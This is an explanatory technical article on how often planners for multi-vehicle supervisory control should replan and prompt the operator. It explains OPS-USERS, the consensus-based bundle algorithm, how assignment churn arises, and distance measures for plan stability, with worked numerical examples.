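# Replanning frequency and plan stability when one person supervises many vehicles

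## One operator, several vehicles and a planner that keeps recomputing

An unmanned vehicle has usually needed at least one trained person to run it, and often several. In multi-vehicle supervisory control, one person directs a team of drones, robot boats or ground robots, while software steers them, plans their routes and handles task allocation, which means deciding which vehicle does which task and in what order. The situation changes while the vehicles are out, so the software replans, computing new allocations while the old one is still under way. A computer can do this every few seconds. The operator has to follow the plan, and in many designs approve or correct it, and nobody can do that every few seconds for long. Designers therefore have to decide how often the plan may change and how often to show the operator a change.

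Much of the experimental work on these questions used one test bed, the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, or OPS-USERS ("UxV" stands for an unmanned vehicle of any kind). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Aurora Flight Sciences developed it around 2010, with support from the US Office of Naval Research. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a team made up of a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The team searches an area for an unknown number of moving targets, tracks those it finds and destroys the hostile ones. The experiments were simulations, though people have used the same displays to control small real vehicles in the air and on the ground.

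### Why the allocation has to change

The most obvious reason to replan is that new tasks keep arriving. When a sensor passes over a target in OPS-USERS, the operator labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. A hostile or unknown target gets a tracking task, and a hostile one also gets a task to neutralise it. Vehicles track a target by revisiting it, because watching it continuously would tie them up. Each time a vehicle finishes a track task, it creates the next one, timed by how fast the uncertainty about the target's position will grow, so there is a steady supply of tasks even when nobody finds anything new. If a vehicle returns after the uncertainty has grown too large, the system counts the target as lost and the search for it starts again.

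The planner's estimates shift even when no task appears. OPS-USERS divides the map into cells and gives each cell *i* a probability *pᵢ* that it hides at least one undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes a fraction *fᵢ* of the cell and finds nothing new, the probability falls:

*pᵢ(t + 1) = pᵢ(t) · (1 − fᵢ(t))*

The probability that a cell contains a target drops from 0.20 to 0.10 after a sensor has covered half of the cell. Probability also spreads between neighbouring cells because the targets move. In one time step *dt*, the chance that a target crosses into a particular neighbour is *v · dt / (n · e)*, where *v* is the target's expected speed, *n* the number of unobstructed neighbouring cells and *e* the length of the cell's edge in that direction. The map therefore changes a little at every step, and so does the value of every search route. Vehicles also broadcast their planned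 paths, and a vehicle earns no reward for cells that another vehicle's path will already cover, so one detour can change the value of the other vehicles' routes.

Vehicles also drop out. In OPS-USERS they do so only to return to base, which each vehicle must do before its fuel runs out and may do earlier if that lets it fit in more tasks. Cummings and colleagues assumed that no vehicle could be destroyed, and their planner did not allow for breakdowns. In the field, when a drone is lost, the other vehicles have to take on its remaining tasks.

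An operator who thinks the vehicles are neglecting part of the map can also add a search task there, which forces a reallocation. New orders from above have the same effect. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes an experiment in which new rules of engagement arrived every five minutes of a twenty-minute mission. The first set put searching first and forbade destroying anything, while the last made every hostile target a high priority for destruction, so no single allocation could have served both.

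### The task list and the assignments beneath it

OPS-USERS splits planning between the ground and the vehicles. The ground control station holds the operator's displays and a program called the central mission manager, which helps the operator choose the tasks. Every vehicle carries a processor with a planning module, and these modules together decide which vehicle does each task.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, define the strategic-level plan as the list of tasks the operator has approved for the team, and the tactical-level plan as the assignment of those tasks to particular vehicles. The operator controls the strategic-level plan but cannot order a particular vehicle to do a particular task. The vehicles assign the approved tasks among themselves using an auction method, the consensus-based bundle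 algorithm (CBBA), and may swap them without the operator's approval.

The designers chose this arrangement because vehicles that communicate with each other can repair a plan faster than a person or a central computer could, and can keep working when the radio link to the ground fails. It also gives the operator less to do. But the boat and the fixed-wing drone can trade targets while the task list stays exactly as the operator left it, so a stable task list doesn't guarantee stable vehicle assignments.

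### From proposal to execution

Suppose a sensor has just picked up a hostile boat. The operator sees it on the main screen, a map display with icons for vehicles, targets and search tasks. The screen also has a timeline of mission events, a chat window to a simulated command centre and a small plot comparing the current plan's score with the planner's predicted score for a new one. After receiving an alert that a target needs identifying, the operator labels the boat hostile and gives it a priority.

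When tasks are added, the ground station works out a schedule that includes them, using its own centralised copy of the task planner. The schedule is therefore a forecast of how the vehicles will bid, not yet an agreement among them. If it beats the current plan by a set margin, the replan button on the map turns green and flashes, and an alert sounds. Cummings and colleagues give the margin as 10 per cent. Clare's *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010) gives 5 per cent for the same test bed, presumably because the setting differed between versions.

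The operator can press the button when it is lit, ignore it, or press it when it is not lit. Pressing it opens the second screen, the Schedule Comparison Tool. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, the operator had one display, as a soldier with a laptop would, so the two screens alternated and the operator could not see the map while considering a plan.

Three shapes stand side by side at the top of the Schedule Comparison Tool:

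- the current schedule, in grey, which the team is carrying out;
- the working schedule, in blue, which the operator can alter;
- the proposed schedule, in green, which is the planner's latest.

A grid in the upper half of each shape shows how much area the vehicles would search under that schedule. Bars below it show what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule covers. Fuller colour means a better plan, so the operator can compare schedules at a glance. The shapes don't show how much one schedule differs from another, so two could look equally full even if every vehicle had a different job in the second.

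When the tool opens, the working schedule is a copy of the proposed one. If it leaves out a task the operator cares about, the operator can drag that task into a triangle labelled "assign", and the planner tries to build a schedule that includes it. If the planner can't, because there is too little time or fuel or because higher-priority tasks conflict with it, the task pops back out. The operator can repeat this "what if" query as often as time allows, then either accept a schedule or cancel and keep the current one.

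When the operator accepts a plan, the ground station sends the vehicles only a prioritised task list. They bid on the tasks, settle the assignments and start work. The armed drone follows the boat but waits for the operator, who must separately confirm that the target is hostile and approve the release of the weapon. If the operator ignores the green button instead of accepting the plan, the vehicles continue with the last approved list and can still swap the tasks on it.

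Clare's thesis rated this division of authority on a scale from −2, where the software fills a role alone, to 2, where the person does. Control over when the process starts and moves forward scored 2, the final choice of plan scored 1, and the generation of plans scored −1. The operator is therefore formally in charge, but the planner generates almost all the options.

### Three intervals

"How often does the system replan?" has at least three answers for a set-up like this. The computation interval is the time between two runs of the planning algorithm. The prompt interval is the time between two alerts telling the operator that a new plan is ready to look at. The review interval is the time between two occasions on which the operator actually opens and considers one. In the ten-minute test sessions that Cummings and colleagues ran, these were far apart:

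| Event | Time between events | Number in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles share data and run the tactical planner | 1 second | 600 |
| A nominally better plan becomes available | about 10 seconds | about 60 |
| The operator receives a prompt | 30, 45 or 120 seconds | about 20, 13 or 5 |
| The operator reviews a plan | up to the operator | varies |

The computation interval depends on the hardware and the algorithm. The planner took less than a second to allocate ten tasks among four vehicles. In each one-second cycle, the vehicles also exchanged their positions, intended paths and latest estimates of where the targets were.

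Designers choose when the system prompts the operator. If the threshold alone controlled the green button, it would light at irregular intervals. To keep the experiment controlled, Cummings and colleagues fixed the interval, give or take five seconds, and held back the plans in between. At the 120-second setting, about eleven out of twelve candidate plans never reached the operator. Clare, Maere and Cummings later gave operators a dial to set the interval from 1 to 360 seconds and an option to turn the prompts off.

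A designer can influence the review interval but cannot set it, because the operator can review the plan without a prompt or let several prompts pass.

The literature blurs these distinctions. Clare, Maere and Cummings use "replanning" for the operator's comparison of the suggested task list with the current one, whether or not the operator then accepts it. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) report in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that rapid replanning can raise workload and lower the performance of the whole system. They mean replanning with a person in the loop, not faster computation alone.

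None of the three intervals measures how much a plan changes. A prompt every 30 seconds might add only one search task, while a prompt every two minutes might send all four vehicles somewhere else. The experiments with fixed prompts did not vary plan stability, the degree to which a new plan keeps the previous plan's assignments.

### Programmes in 2026

Armed forces and manufacturers are now trying to field this kind of control. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a challenge with up to $100 million in awards for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into coordinated action by a mixed fleet. In the announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asked that the human always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled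 drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes the guidance to industry, which requires the software to work over intermittent links and to show the operator accurately what is in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". It also describes a test on 8 January in which one operator designated the targets for a formation of four drones and left the details to the software. On 19 November the Department of War announced progress on the orchestrator, with results to follow when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system for drones that work together under a single operator, and its *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports an Israeli manufacturer's claim to have demonstrated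 one-person control of several aircraft. Computing speed is not the obstacle, since the auction method in Feng's *Task allocation algorithm for large-scale unmanned aerial vehicle group monitoring* (2026) completes its allocation in 3.9 seconds. But DIU's announcement and the accounts in Breaking Defense and Newsroom America give no figure for how often the software should recompute a plan, how often it should prompt the operator, or how much of a plan it may change at once, which leaves those decisions to the builders.

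### Too often and too seldom

Nobody can follow a plan that changes too often. Planners produce schedules in seconds, and Clare, Maere and Cummings warn that an operator who has to approve them at close to that rate can become overloaded. The same operator also has to identify targets, answer the command centre and decide whether to fire.

Long gaps between plan reviews can also delay new tasks. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles do not receive a new task until the operator accepts a plan that contains it, so a track or neutralise task may sit in the queue. Meanwhile, the vehicles can spend their spare time searching, which looks productive on the map but may be the wrong thing to do while a known hostile boat sails away.

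The planner's own score cannot settle whether a new plan is worth adopting. As Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe it, the original score rewarded assigned tasks, weighted by priority, and short switching times between vehicles. It had no term for the effort a person spends on taking in a new plan. Cummings and colleagues point out that such a planner treats even a 1 per cent gain as a better solution, where a person would often call the existing plan good enough. The margin on the green button is a partial remedy because it screens out small gains, but it does not screen out large disruptions. A plan with a predicted gain of 11 per cent lights the button whether it moves one vehicle or all four. The margin also applies only to the task list, so the vehicles can go on trading approved tasks from one second to the next, whatever the button shows.

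## How auction and consensus algorithms reassign tasks

The vehicles in OPS-USERS trade approved tasks through the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents CBBA and a simpler version, CBAA, in which each vehicle holds one task at a time. In CBBA, each vehicle keeps its own record of who has won each task, and neighbouring vehicles compare records until the records agree, without an auctioneer to collect bids and name winners. The method therefore works even when each vehicle's radio reaches only some of the others. A drawback is that one altered bid can change the task assignments of several vehicles.

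### The assignment problem

Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, set the problem out as follows. Let *xᵢⱼ* equal 1 if vehicle *i* has task *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *cᵢⱼ* be the score the team earns when vehicle *i* does task *j*. The best assignment is the one that will

maximise *Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(pᵢ) · xᵢⱼ*

subject to

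- *Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ L* for every vehicle *i*, so that no vehicle holds more than *L* tasks;
- *Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1* for every task *j*, so that no two vehicles hold the same task.

A further condition makes the team assign as many tasks as these limits allow.

The score depends on *pᵢ*, the order in which vehicle *i* visits its tasks, because most tasks are worth less the later a vehicle reaches them. A common scoring rule multiplies the task's basic value by *λ^τ*, where *τ* is the vehicle's arrival time and *λ* is a number below 1. With *λ* at 0.95 per minute, a task with a basic value of 10 is worth 8.1 to a drone that arrives in four minutes and 7.0 to one that arrives in seven. A detour to one task delays every task after it and so lowers their scores.

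Solving the allocation problem exactly is very hard for large teams. Buckman (2018), in *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks*, compares it with the travelling salesperson problem because the number of possible allocations grows exponentially with the numbers of tasks and vehicles. Some earlier auctions let vehicles bid on whole sets of tasks, which made picking the winners complicated. In CBBA, each vehicle builds a single set of tasks, called its bundle, and bids on each task in it separately.

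### Building a bundle

Each vehicle keeps five lists:

| List | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Bundle | The vehicle's own tasks, in the order it added them |
| Path | The same tasks, in the order it will carry them out |
| Winning bids | The highest bid the vehicle knows of for each task |
| Winners | Which vehicle made that bid |
| Time stamps | How recent the vehicle's information about each other vehicle is |

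A drone's bundle and path can list the same tasks in different orders. If a drone claims a distant hostile boat and then a search area on the way there, the boat comes first in its bundle but the search area comes first on its path.

To build the bundle, the vehicle takes every task it doesn't yet hold and tries it at every position in its path. The largest increase in the path's total score is the task's marginal score:

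*cᵢⱼ = maxₙ S(pᵢ with j inserted at position n) − S(pᵢ)*

The vehicle considers only tasks whose marginal score beats the winning bid on its list. It picks the one with the highest marginal score, adds it to the end of the bundle and inserts it at the best place in the path. It then records that score as the winning bid and itself as the winner. It repeats these steps until the bundle is full or no remaining task has a marginal score above its winning bid.

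The method is greedy, meaning the vehicle takes the best next task each time without checking whether a different first choice would have led to a better set.

### Settling conflicts

Several vehicles will usually have claimed the same task by this point. Each vehicle therefore sends its winning bids, winners and time stamps to its neighbours. The receiving vehicle goes through the tasks and does one of three things with its own entry for each:

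- update, which copies the sender's bid and winner;
- reset, which clears the entry so that the task has no winner;
- leave, which changes nothing and is the default.

When two vehicles compare records, how the receiver updates its own depends on which vehicle each lists as the task's winner. If each lists itself, the higher bid wins. If each lists the other, at least one record is out of date, and the receiver resets its entry. If they disagree about a third vehicle, the time stamps show which of the two heard from it more recently, whether directly or through intermediaries.

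A vehicle that loses a task in this exchange must remove it from its bundle, along with every task it added afterwards. It calculated its bids for those later tasks on the assumption that it would also do the lost one, so those bids are no longer accurate. The vehicle then returns to bundle building, and the two phases alternate until nothing changes.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The process is certain to end if a task's marginal score never rises as the vehicle adds other tasks to its bundle. Choi and colleagues call this property diminishing marginal gain. In symbols, for any bundle *b* and any further tasks *b′*,

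*cᵢⱼ[b] ≥ cᵢⱼ[b followed by b′]*

The time-discounted score has this property because an extra stop can only delay the vehicle's arrival elsewhere. The property fails when two tasks are worth more together than apart.

In Buckman's account of the proof, the team then agrees on the highest bids first. No vehicle can beat the highest bid in the team, so that bid spreads from neighbour to neighbour until every vehicle has recorded it. This takes at most *D* rounds, where *D* is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two vehicles that are furthest apart. The next-highest bid, given the first assignment, then spreads in the same way. With *N* tasks, the team agrees within about *N · D* rounds, so ten tasks and a diameter of three need at most about thirty. The result is identical to what a central planner would produce by repeatedly assigning the pair of vehicle and task that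 adds most to the score.

Greedy choices can be poor, but under the same condition CBBA's total score is at least 50 per cent of the best possible. Bertuccelli and colleagues reported that in numerical tests it came within about 93 per cent of the optimum. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) restates the 50 per cent guarantee for problems in which the aim is to maximise a sum of scores.

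*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared allocation methods on a simulated task in which four robots had to visit ten known targets on a grid. One method was asynchronous CBBA (ACBBA), in which each vehicle handles messages as they arrive instead of in synchronised rounds. When every message got through, the median total distance under ACBBA was 61.5 steps, against 50.0 for the best method, a genetic algorithm that evolves whole team plans. The longest single route was 40.0 steps under ACBBA and 21.0 under the genetic algorithm. ACBBA took 87 milliseconds of computing and the genetic algorithm took 1.35 seconds. A designer who cares about when the last vehicle finishes therefore shouldn't rely on the older 93 per cent figure, although these results don't contradict it, since the benchmark measured distance and the genetic algorithm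 could optimise the longest route directly.

Neither percentage measures stability, because two plans can both score 93 per cent of the optimum and have no assignments in common.

### One changed score, three new assignments

Take three vehicles that can each hold one task. Their scores are:

| Vehicle | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
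| C | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

A and B both bid first on task 1, while C bids 7.2 on task 3. A outbids B by 0.1 and wins task 1. B then bids 8.0 on task 3, which beats C's bid, so C switches to task 2. The final plan assigns task 1 to A, task 3 to B and task 2 to C, for a total of 25.0.

Now B's score for task 1 rises from 9.9 to 10.1, perhaps because B has drifted slightly closer. The vehicles clear their bundles and rerun the auction, and this time B wins task 1. A's best remaining option is task 2, at 8.0, and C keeps task 3 because B no longer needs a second choice. The plan is B1, A2, C3, with a total score of 25.3.

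The old plan would still have been worth 25.0, so all three vehicles switched tasks for a gain of 1.2 per cent, even though nothing about A or C had changed. OPS-USERS would not have prompted the operator, because the task list stayed the same.

The change in B's score may only be estimation error. Suppose B's true score stays at 9.9, but each new estimate carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. B's bid then beats A's in about 31 per cent of runs, and two consecutive runs produce different plans about 43 per cent of the time. Bertuccelli and colleagues warned that CBBA assignments can be extremely sensitive to this kind of noise. This sensitivity is one cause of churn, the repeated reassignment of vehicles for little or no real gain.

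### How a release spreads

A vehicle that loses a task must also release every task it added to its bundle afterwards, so one loss can free several tasks when bundles are long. Suppose a drone has added tasks 4, 7, 2 and 9 in that order, and another vehicle beats its bid for task 7. The drone keeps task 4 but has to release 7, 2 and 9, even though no other vehicle was competing for the last two. Under diminishing marginal gain, a vehicle's bids fall from the start of its bundle to the end, so its earliest tasks are the hardest for other vehicles to win, but losing one of them releases the most tasks.

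The disturbance can then spread in two ways. Vehicles with room in their bundles can bid for the freed tasks and reroute when they win. The drone also bids again, now with a shorter path. A task's marginal score never falls when the bundle shrinks, so the drone's new bids are at least as high as its old ones. One of these bids may now beat a third vehicle's, and that vehicle must then release its own later tasks. The convergence proof shows that the chain stops, but it may have passed through the whole team by then.

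Vehicles could avoid much of this by keeping their bundles and fitting each new task in around them. Buckman explains why that works badly. A vehicle with a full bundle cannot bid on the new task at all, even if it is the only one nearby. A vehicle with room tends to put the new task last, because its bid has to account for the delay to everything it has already promised to do. With a constant discount rate, the bid for inserting a new task is

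*(discounted value of the new task) − (1 − λ^δ) · (value of the tasks it delays)*

where *δ* is the length of the delay. Consider a new task with a basic value of 10 and the same discount of 0.95 per minute. A drone could reach it in two minutes, when it would be worth 9.0, but the detour would hold up other tasks worth 30 by four minutes and cost 5.6. The bid would be about 3.5. If the drone left the task until last and arrived after twenty minutes, the task would be worth 3.6 with no delay to anything else. The drone therefore puts the urgent task at the end of its path. Had the task been known from the start, it could have taken an early place before the others were there to be delayed.

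The thorough remedy is to clear all the bundles and rerun the auction with old and new tasks together. Vehicles then bid on the new task on the same terms as the old ones, and any existing assignment can change. Buckman's algorithm compromises by clearing only part of each bundle.

### Lost messages and conflicting data

The proof of convergence assumes a fixed network and synchronized messages between vehicles. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extended ACBBA for real-time use, where neither assumption holds. The vehicles still cannot settle a conflict until the relevant bids reach them.

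Lott and Honary tested what happens when bids don't arrive. In this part of their benchmark, the robots stood still and the ten targets never changed, so only the exchange of messages could upset an allocation. They counted an allocation as stable if it appeared at the end of three consecutive rounds and then lasted ten more. ACBBA produced a stable allocation in 98 of 100 trials with perfect delivery, and in 9 when the simulator dropped half the messages at random. In another 26 of the trials with dropped messages, the robots reached a complete allocation without conflicts but didn't keep it long enough to count as stable.

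The release rule is probably not the main cause of the instability. Another method, Performance Impact (PI), removes only the lost task and recalculates the scores of the rest, yet it was stable in only 70 trials with perfect delivery and in 3 with half the messages lost. Two other methods, HIPC and DMCHBA, were stable in every trial at both levels of message loss. In HIPC, each robot predicts its teammates' plans as well as making its own. In DMCHBA, each robot solves the whole assignment problem for itself and sends no bids. The test suited DMCHBA particularly well because every robot had the same list of targets and starting positions. Robots with different data could each solve the problem correctly and still arrive at conflicting plans.

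Message loss also changes how far ahead a vehicle should plan. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, varied the maximum bundle length in the same kind of mission. With perfect delivery, going from one task per bundle to twelve cut the team's total travel under ACBBA from 80.9 to 65.6 steps, but lengthened the longest route from 23.4 to 34.1. When a quarter of the messages were lost, total travel rose by 19.7 per cent with one-task bundles, to roughly 97 steps, and by 64.7 per cent with twelve-task bundles, to roughly 108, so the longer bundles now led to more travel. A bundle length of two gave the least travel. Lott and Honary suggest that longer bundles leave more outdated claims unresolved when messages fail. This fits the results, although they measured travel and not the claims.

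Sending fewer messages need not worsen the allocation, provided the important ones arrive. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) describes a version of CBBA in which events trigger the broadcasts. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* reports that this version reduced communication by 52 per cent with no loss in allocation performance.

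A longer break in contact is more disruptive. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, consider rescue drones with a radio range of 250 metres, which keep splitting into groups that cannot communicate with each other. Two groups may each send a drone to the same distant task. When the groups meet, the drones settle the conflict by comparing current bids and ignore how far each has already flown. Assignments can then oscillate. Ignoring that distance is rational because the flight can't be undone, but the losing drone is now far from the other tasks it could have done, and Liu and Zhang note that it often misses their deadlines.

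Liu and Zhang's method protects a drone that is serving a task or making its final approach, and discourages drones from taking tasks far from their own area. In simulation it completed about 80 per cent of tasks, about seven percentage points more than CBBA and PI under the same conditions, but the drones sent more messages and flew some redundant distance. Because Liu and Zhang changed several things at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the protection alone.

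Vehicles may also have different data about their surroundings. CBBA handles this better than methods that require all vehicles to have the same data first, because the vehicles only have to agree on the winning bids. A and B can have different estimates of a boat's position and still agree on which of them is assigned to it. But the highest bid wins, so a vehicle that overestimates its score is more likely to get the task than one that underestimates it. When a better reading corrects the overestimate, the vehicle's score drops, and the task may go to another vehicle at the next auction.

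### Central planning over a receding horizon

A central planner avoids the exchange of bids. In receding-horizon task assignment, one computer gathers all the data and finds the best assignment over a limited time window, such as the next ten minutes. The vehicles carry out the first part of that plan. The computer then moves the window forward and solves the problem again with new data.

In the three-vehicle example, an exact optimiser would have avoided the switch. With the original scores, the best plan already assigns B to task 1, A to task 2 and C to task 3, for a total of 25.1. The auction misses this plan because it settles the highest single bid first, which is A's bid of 10.0 for task 1. When B's score rises to 10.1, the optimiser keeps the same plan.

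The optimiser also has a tipping point. If B's score for task 1 falls to 9.7, the optimiser's current plan is worth 24.9 and A1, B3, C2 is worth 25.0, so all three vehicles switch tasks for a gain of 0.4 per cent. The auction changes plans when B's score crosses 10.0 and the optimiser when it crosses 9.8, and in both cases the two plans are almost equally good. However, the optimiser never switches to a plan that is worse by its own scores, while the auction can. If B's score drops back from 10.1 to 9.9, the plan in force is worth 25.1, and a fresh auction replaces it with one worth 25.0.

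The moving window can also change assignments. A task just beyond the horizon is left out of one run but may be counted in full in the next, which can change the best choice even for vehicles far from it.

Designers of central systems do run into these problems. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) analyses a scheduler that matches vehicles to pickup requests at minimum cost and solves the matching again at every decision point. Any assignment can change until the vehicle reaches its pickup. This makes the scheduler responsive, but it also lets an attacking vehicle repeatedly push honest vehicles off their targets by changing its false reports. In *LAEI* (2026), a mothership considers swapping the destinations of two drones at a time and does so only if the swap saves more than a set margin, meant to stop the drones from swapping back and forth.

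### How many assignments change

The most useful number for an operator would be how many vehicles change task at a typical replan, but the recent evaluations of decentralised methods don't report it. Lott and Honary's benchmark reports travel, messages, duplicate visits, stability and computing time, and their work on bundle length reports travel and how evenly the robots shared it.

The benchmark gives only indirect evidence of how often tasks are reassigned. In its simulated missions, a robot runs its allocation algorithm only when it has no valid target or its current assignment has been cleared. With ten fixed targets, four robots and perfect communication, ACBBA ran an average of 108 times per mission and the single-task CBAA 81 times. Some of those runs must have given a robot back the target it had just lost, or found nothing for it to do, so the totals don't count reassignments alone.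 Still, about ten runs would have been enough if every robot had got a target and kept it until it arrived.

Messages from teammates, completed tasks and repairs to broken plans trigger runs of the allocation algorithm, as new tasks do. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, Lott and Honary (2026) held back new tasks and released them to the robots in batches, so that the team had to absorb new work less often. In 30 of 48 comparisons, batching reduced both the number of runs and the computing time but slowed service. In 11, it increased both the number of runs and the computing time. A batch of tasks can trigger more follow-up runs than the same tasks arriving one at a time.

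Some designs prevent reassignment by rule. The method in *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removes a task from consideration as soon as a drone has it, so a new arrival can't reshuffle tasks that other drones are already flying to. Each drone receives its next task only when it has finished the last one. Planning takes about 0.0003 seconds, and the routes are 9.57 per cent longer than those from simulated annealing, a much slower search method. That figure reflects all of the method's shortcuts together, so it doesn't show how much of the extra length comes from leaving assigned tasks alone.

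## What churn is and how to measure it

Churn is repeated reassignment that brings little or no real gain. It cannot be identified just by counting changed assignments, because some changes are needed, such as when a new target appears or a vehicle runs low on fuel.

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) uses the word more broadly. It defines "assignment churn" as the total change in robot-task assignments between two consecutive runs of the optimiser, whatever caused it. The paper's planner reassigns work from robots that seem to be failing. When a spare robot takes over from a broken one, the handover counts as churn, even though the task would otherwise go unfinished. This definition measures the size of a change, but a designer also needs to know whether the change was necessary.

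### A drone between two targets

In 2004 Mehdi Alighanbari, Luca Bertuccelli and Jonathan How illustrated churn with one vehicle and two targets. The planner sends the vehicle to whichever target currently looks more valuable. Sensor noise keeps changing which one that is, so the vehicle sets off for one, turns back for the other, and turns again at a later update without having reached either.

In an invented example, a drone starts halfway between two equally valuable targets, 5 kilometres from each, and flies at one kilometre a minute. A direct flight to either target takes five minutes. But suppose the planner ignores distance and chooses a target again every 30 seconds, each time with fresh and independent errors in its estimates. Each half-kilometre leg is then equally likely to go either way, so the drone follows a random walk. It needs (5 / 0.5)² = 100 legs on average to reach a target,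 which takes 50 minutes. If the planner chooses every three seconds instead, the legs shrink to 50 metres and the average flight grows to more than eight hours. A real planner would do better, because the nearer target gains value as the drone approaches and successive errors are rarely independent, but replanning more often can still lengthen the flight.

Control engineers see the same fault in high-bandwidth controllers. A controller's bandwidth is, roughly, how fast a fluctuation can be before the controller stops following it. A high-bandwidth autopilot corrects quickly for a gust of wind, but it also responds to errors in its instruments. Similarly, a planner that reacts at once to every update recomputes the plan from the latest data and keeps no memory of the last one, so a random dip in an estimate has the same effect as a target that has really moved. Alighanbari's 2007 doctoral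 thesis, *Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs*, links churning to changes in "situational awareness" during replanning, which here means the information the planner works from, not the operator's grasp of events.

The planner's score doesn't reveal churn, because each turn the drone makes looks like an improvement given the latest estimates. Churn becomes visible when plans are compared over several runs. If the drone switches targets ten times and ends up heading for the one it started with, the log contains ten reassignments, but the first and last plans are identical. A team responding to a stream of real tasks also accumulates changes, but its last plan differs from its first. A return to the original plan is a useful warning sign but doesn't prove churn, because a vehicle may have a good reason to go back, for instance if it left its target to inspect a suspicious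 boat that turned out to be a ferry.

### Counting changed assignments

The simplest measures compare two successive plans entry by entry. In the three-vehicle example, a small rise in one score replaced the plan A1, B3, C2 with A2, B1, C3. Write each plan as a list of nine entries, one for every pairing of vehicle and task, in the order A1, A2, A3, B1 and so on:

*x = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)*

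*x′ = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)*

The overlap of the plans is the product of the two vectors, which counts the assignments they share:

*x · x′ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · x′ᵢⱼ = 0*

An unchanged plan would have scored 3. The number of changed entries is

*d = Σᵢ Σⱼ |x′ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| = 6*

because each vehicle drops one task and picks up another. Cline and colleagues use the same sum, except that their planner can also assign fractions of a robot's effort.

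If the old plan has *n* assignments and the new one *n′*, then *d = n + n′ − 2(x · x′)*. The two measures therefore give the same information as long as the number of assignments stays the same, but they can differ when new tasks arrive. If a fourth task appears and a vehicle with room takes it, the overlap stays at 3, as if the plan had not changed, while *d* rises to 1.

A third measure is the share of vehicles reassigned, which is the number of vehicles whose tasks change divided by the number in the team. Here it is 3/3, or 100 per cent. This measure is the easiest to explain to an operator, but it is coarse, because a drone that loses one of its four tasks counts the same as a drone that loses all four.

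### Plan distance and the order of tasks

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, have a measure of their own. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared two ways of replacing a broken plan: adapting the old one, and planning again from scratch. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) notes that they borrowed the word "stability" from control theory and used it for the new plan's similarity to the old. Their distance between an old plan *π* and a new plan *π′* counts the actions that appear in only one of them:

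*D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|*

If "A does task 1" counts as an action, the three-vehicle replan has a distance of 6, the same as the number of changed entries.

Fox and colleagues found that repairing a plan preserved more of it than planning from scratch. In one of their test domains, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions, while planning from scratch changed 66.0 per cent (quoted in Tewari, 2026, *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*). Much of the change therefore came from the planning method rather than the event that broke the plan.

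This distance ignores order. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, point out that the distance between a plan to do *a₁* then *a₂* and a plan to do *a₂* then *a₁* is zero, although the results may differ. They suggest also comparing causal links, which join an action to a later one that depends on its result. The assignment vectors also ignore order, because they record which vehicle has each task but not when it will do it.

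Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, solve this with the method that programmers use to compare two versions of a file. They find the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, then count the old actions missing from it (*m*) and the new ones outside it (*e*):

*D̂ = (m + e) / (n + n′)*

Suppose a drone was going to do tasks 4, 7, 2 and 9 in that order and now leaves task 7 until last. Both plans keep 4, 2 and 9 in the same order, but the new plan has one action missing and one extra. The two plans contain eight actions in total, so the difference is 2/8, or 0.25. The number of changed entries is zero because the drone still has the same tasks. In the three-vehicle replan, each vehicle has only one task, so there is no order to change. Every vehicle's task is replaced, so the difference is 1, the maximum.

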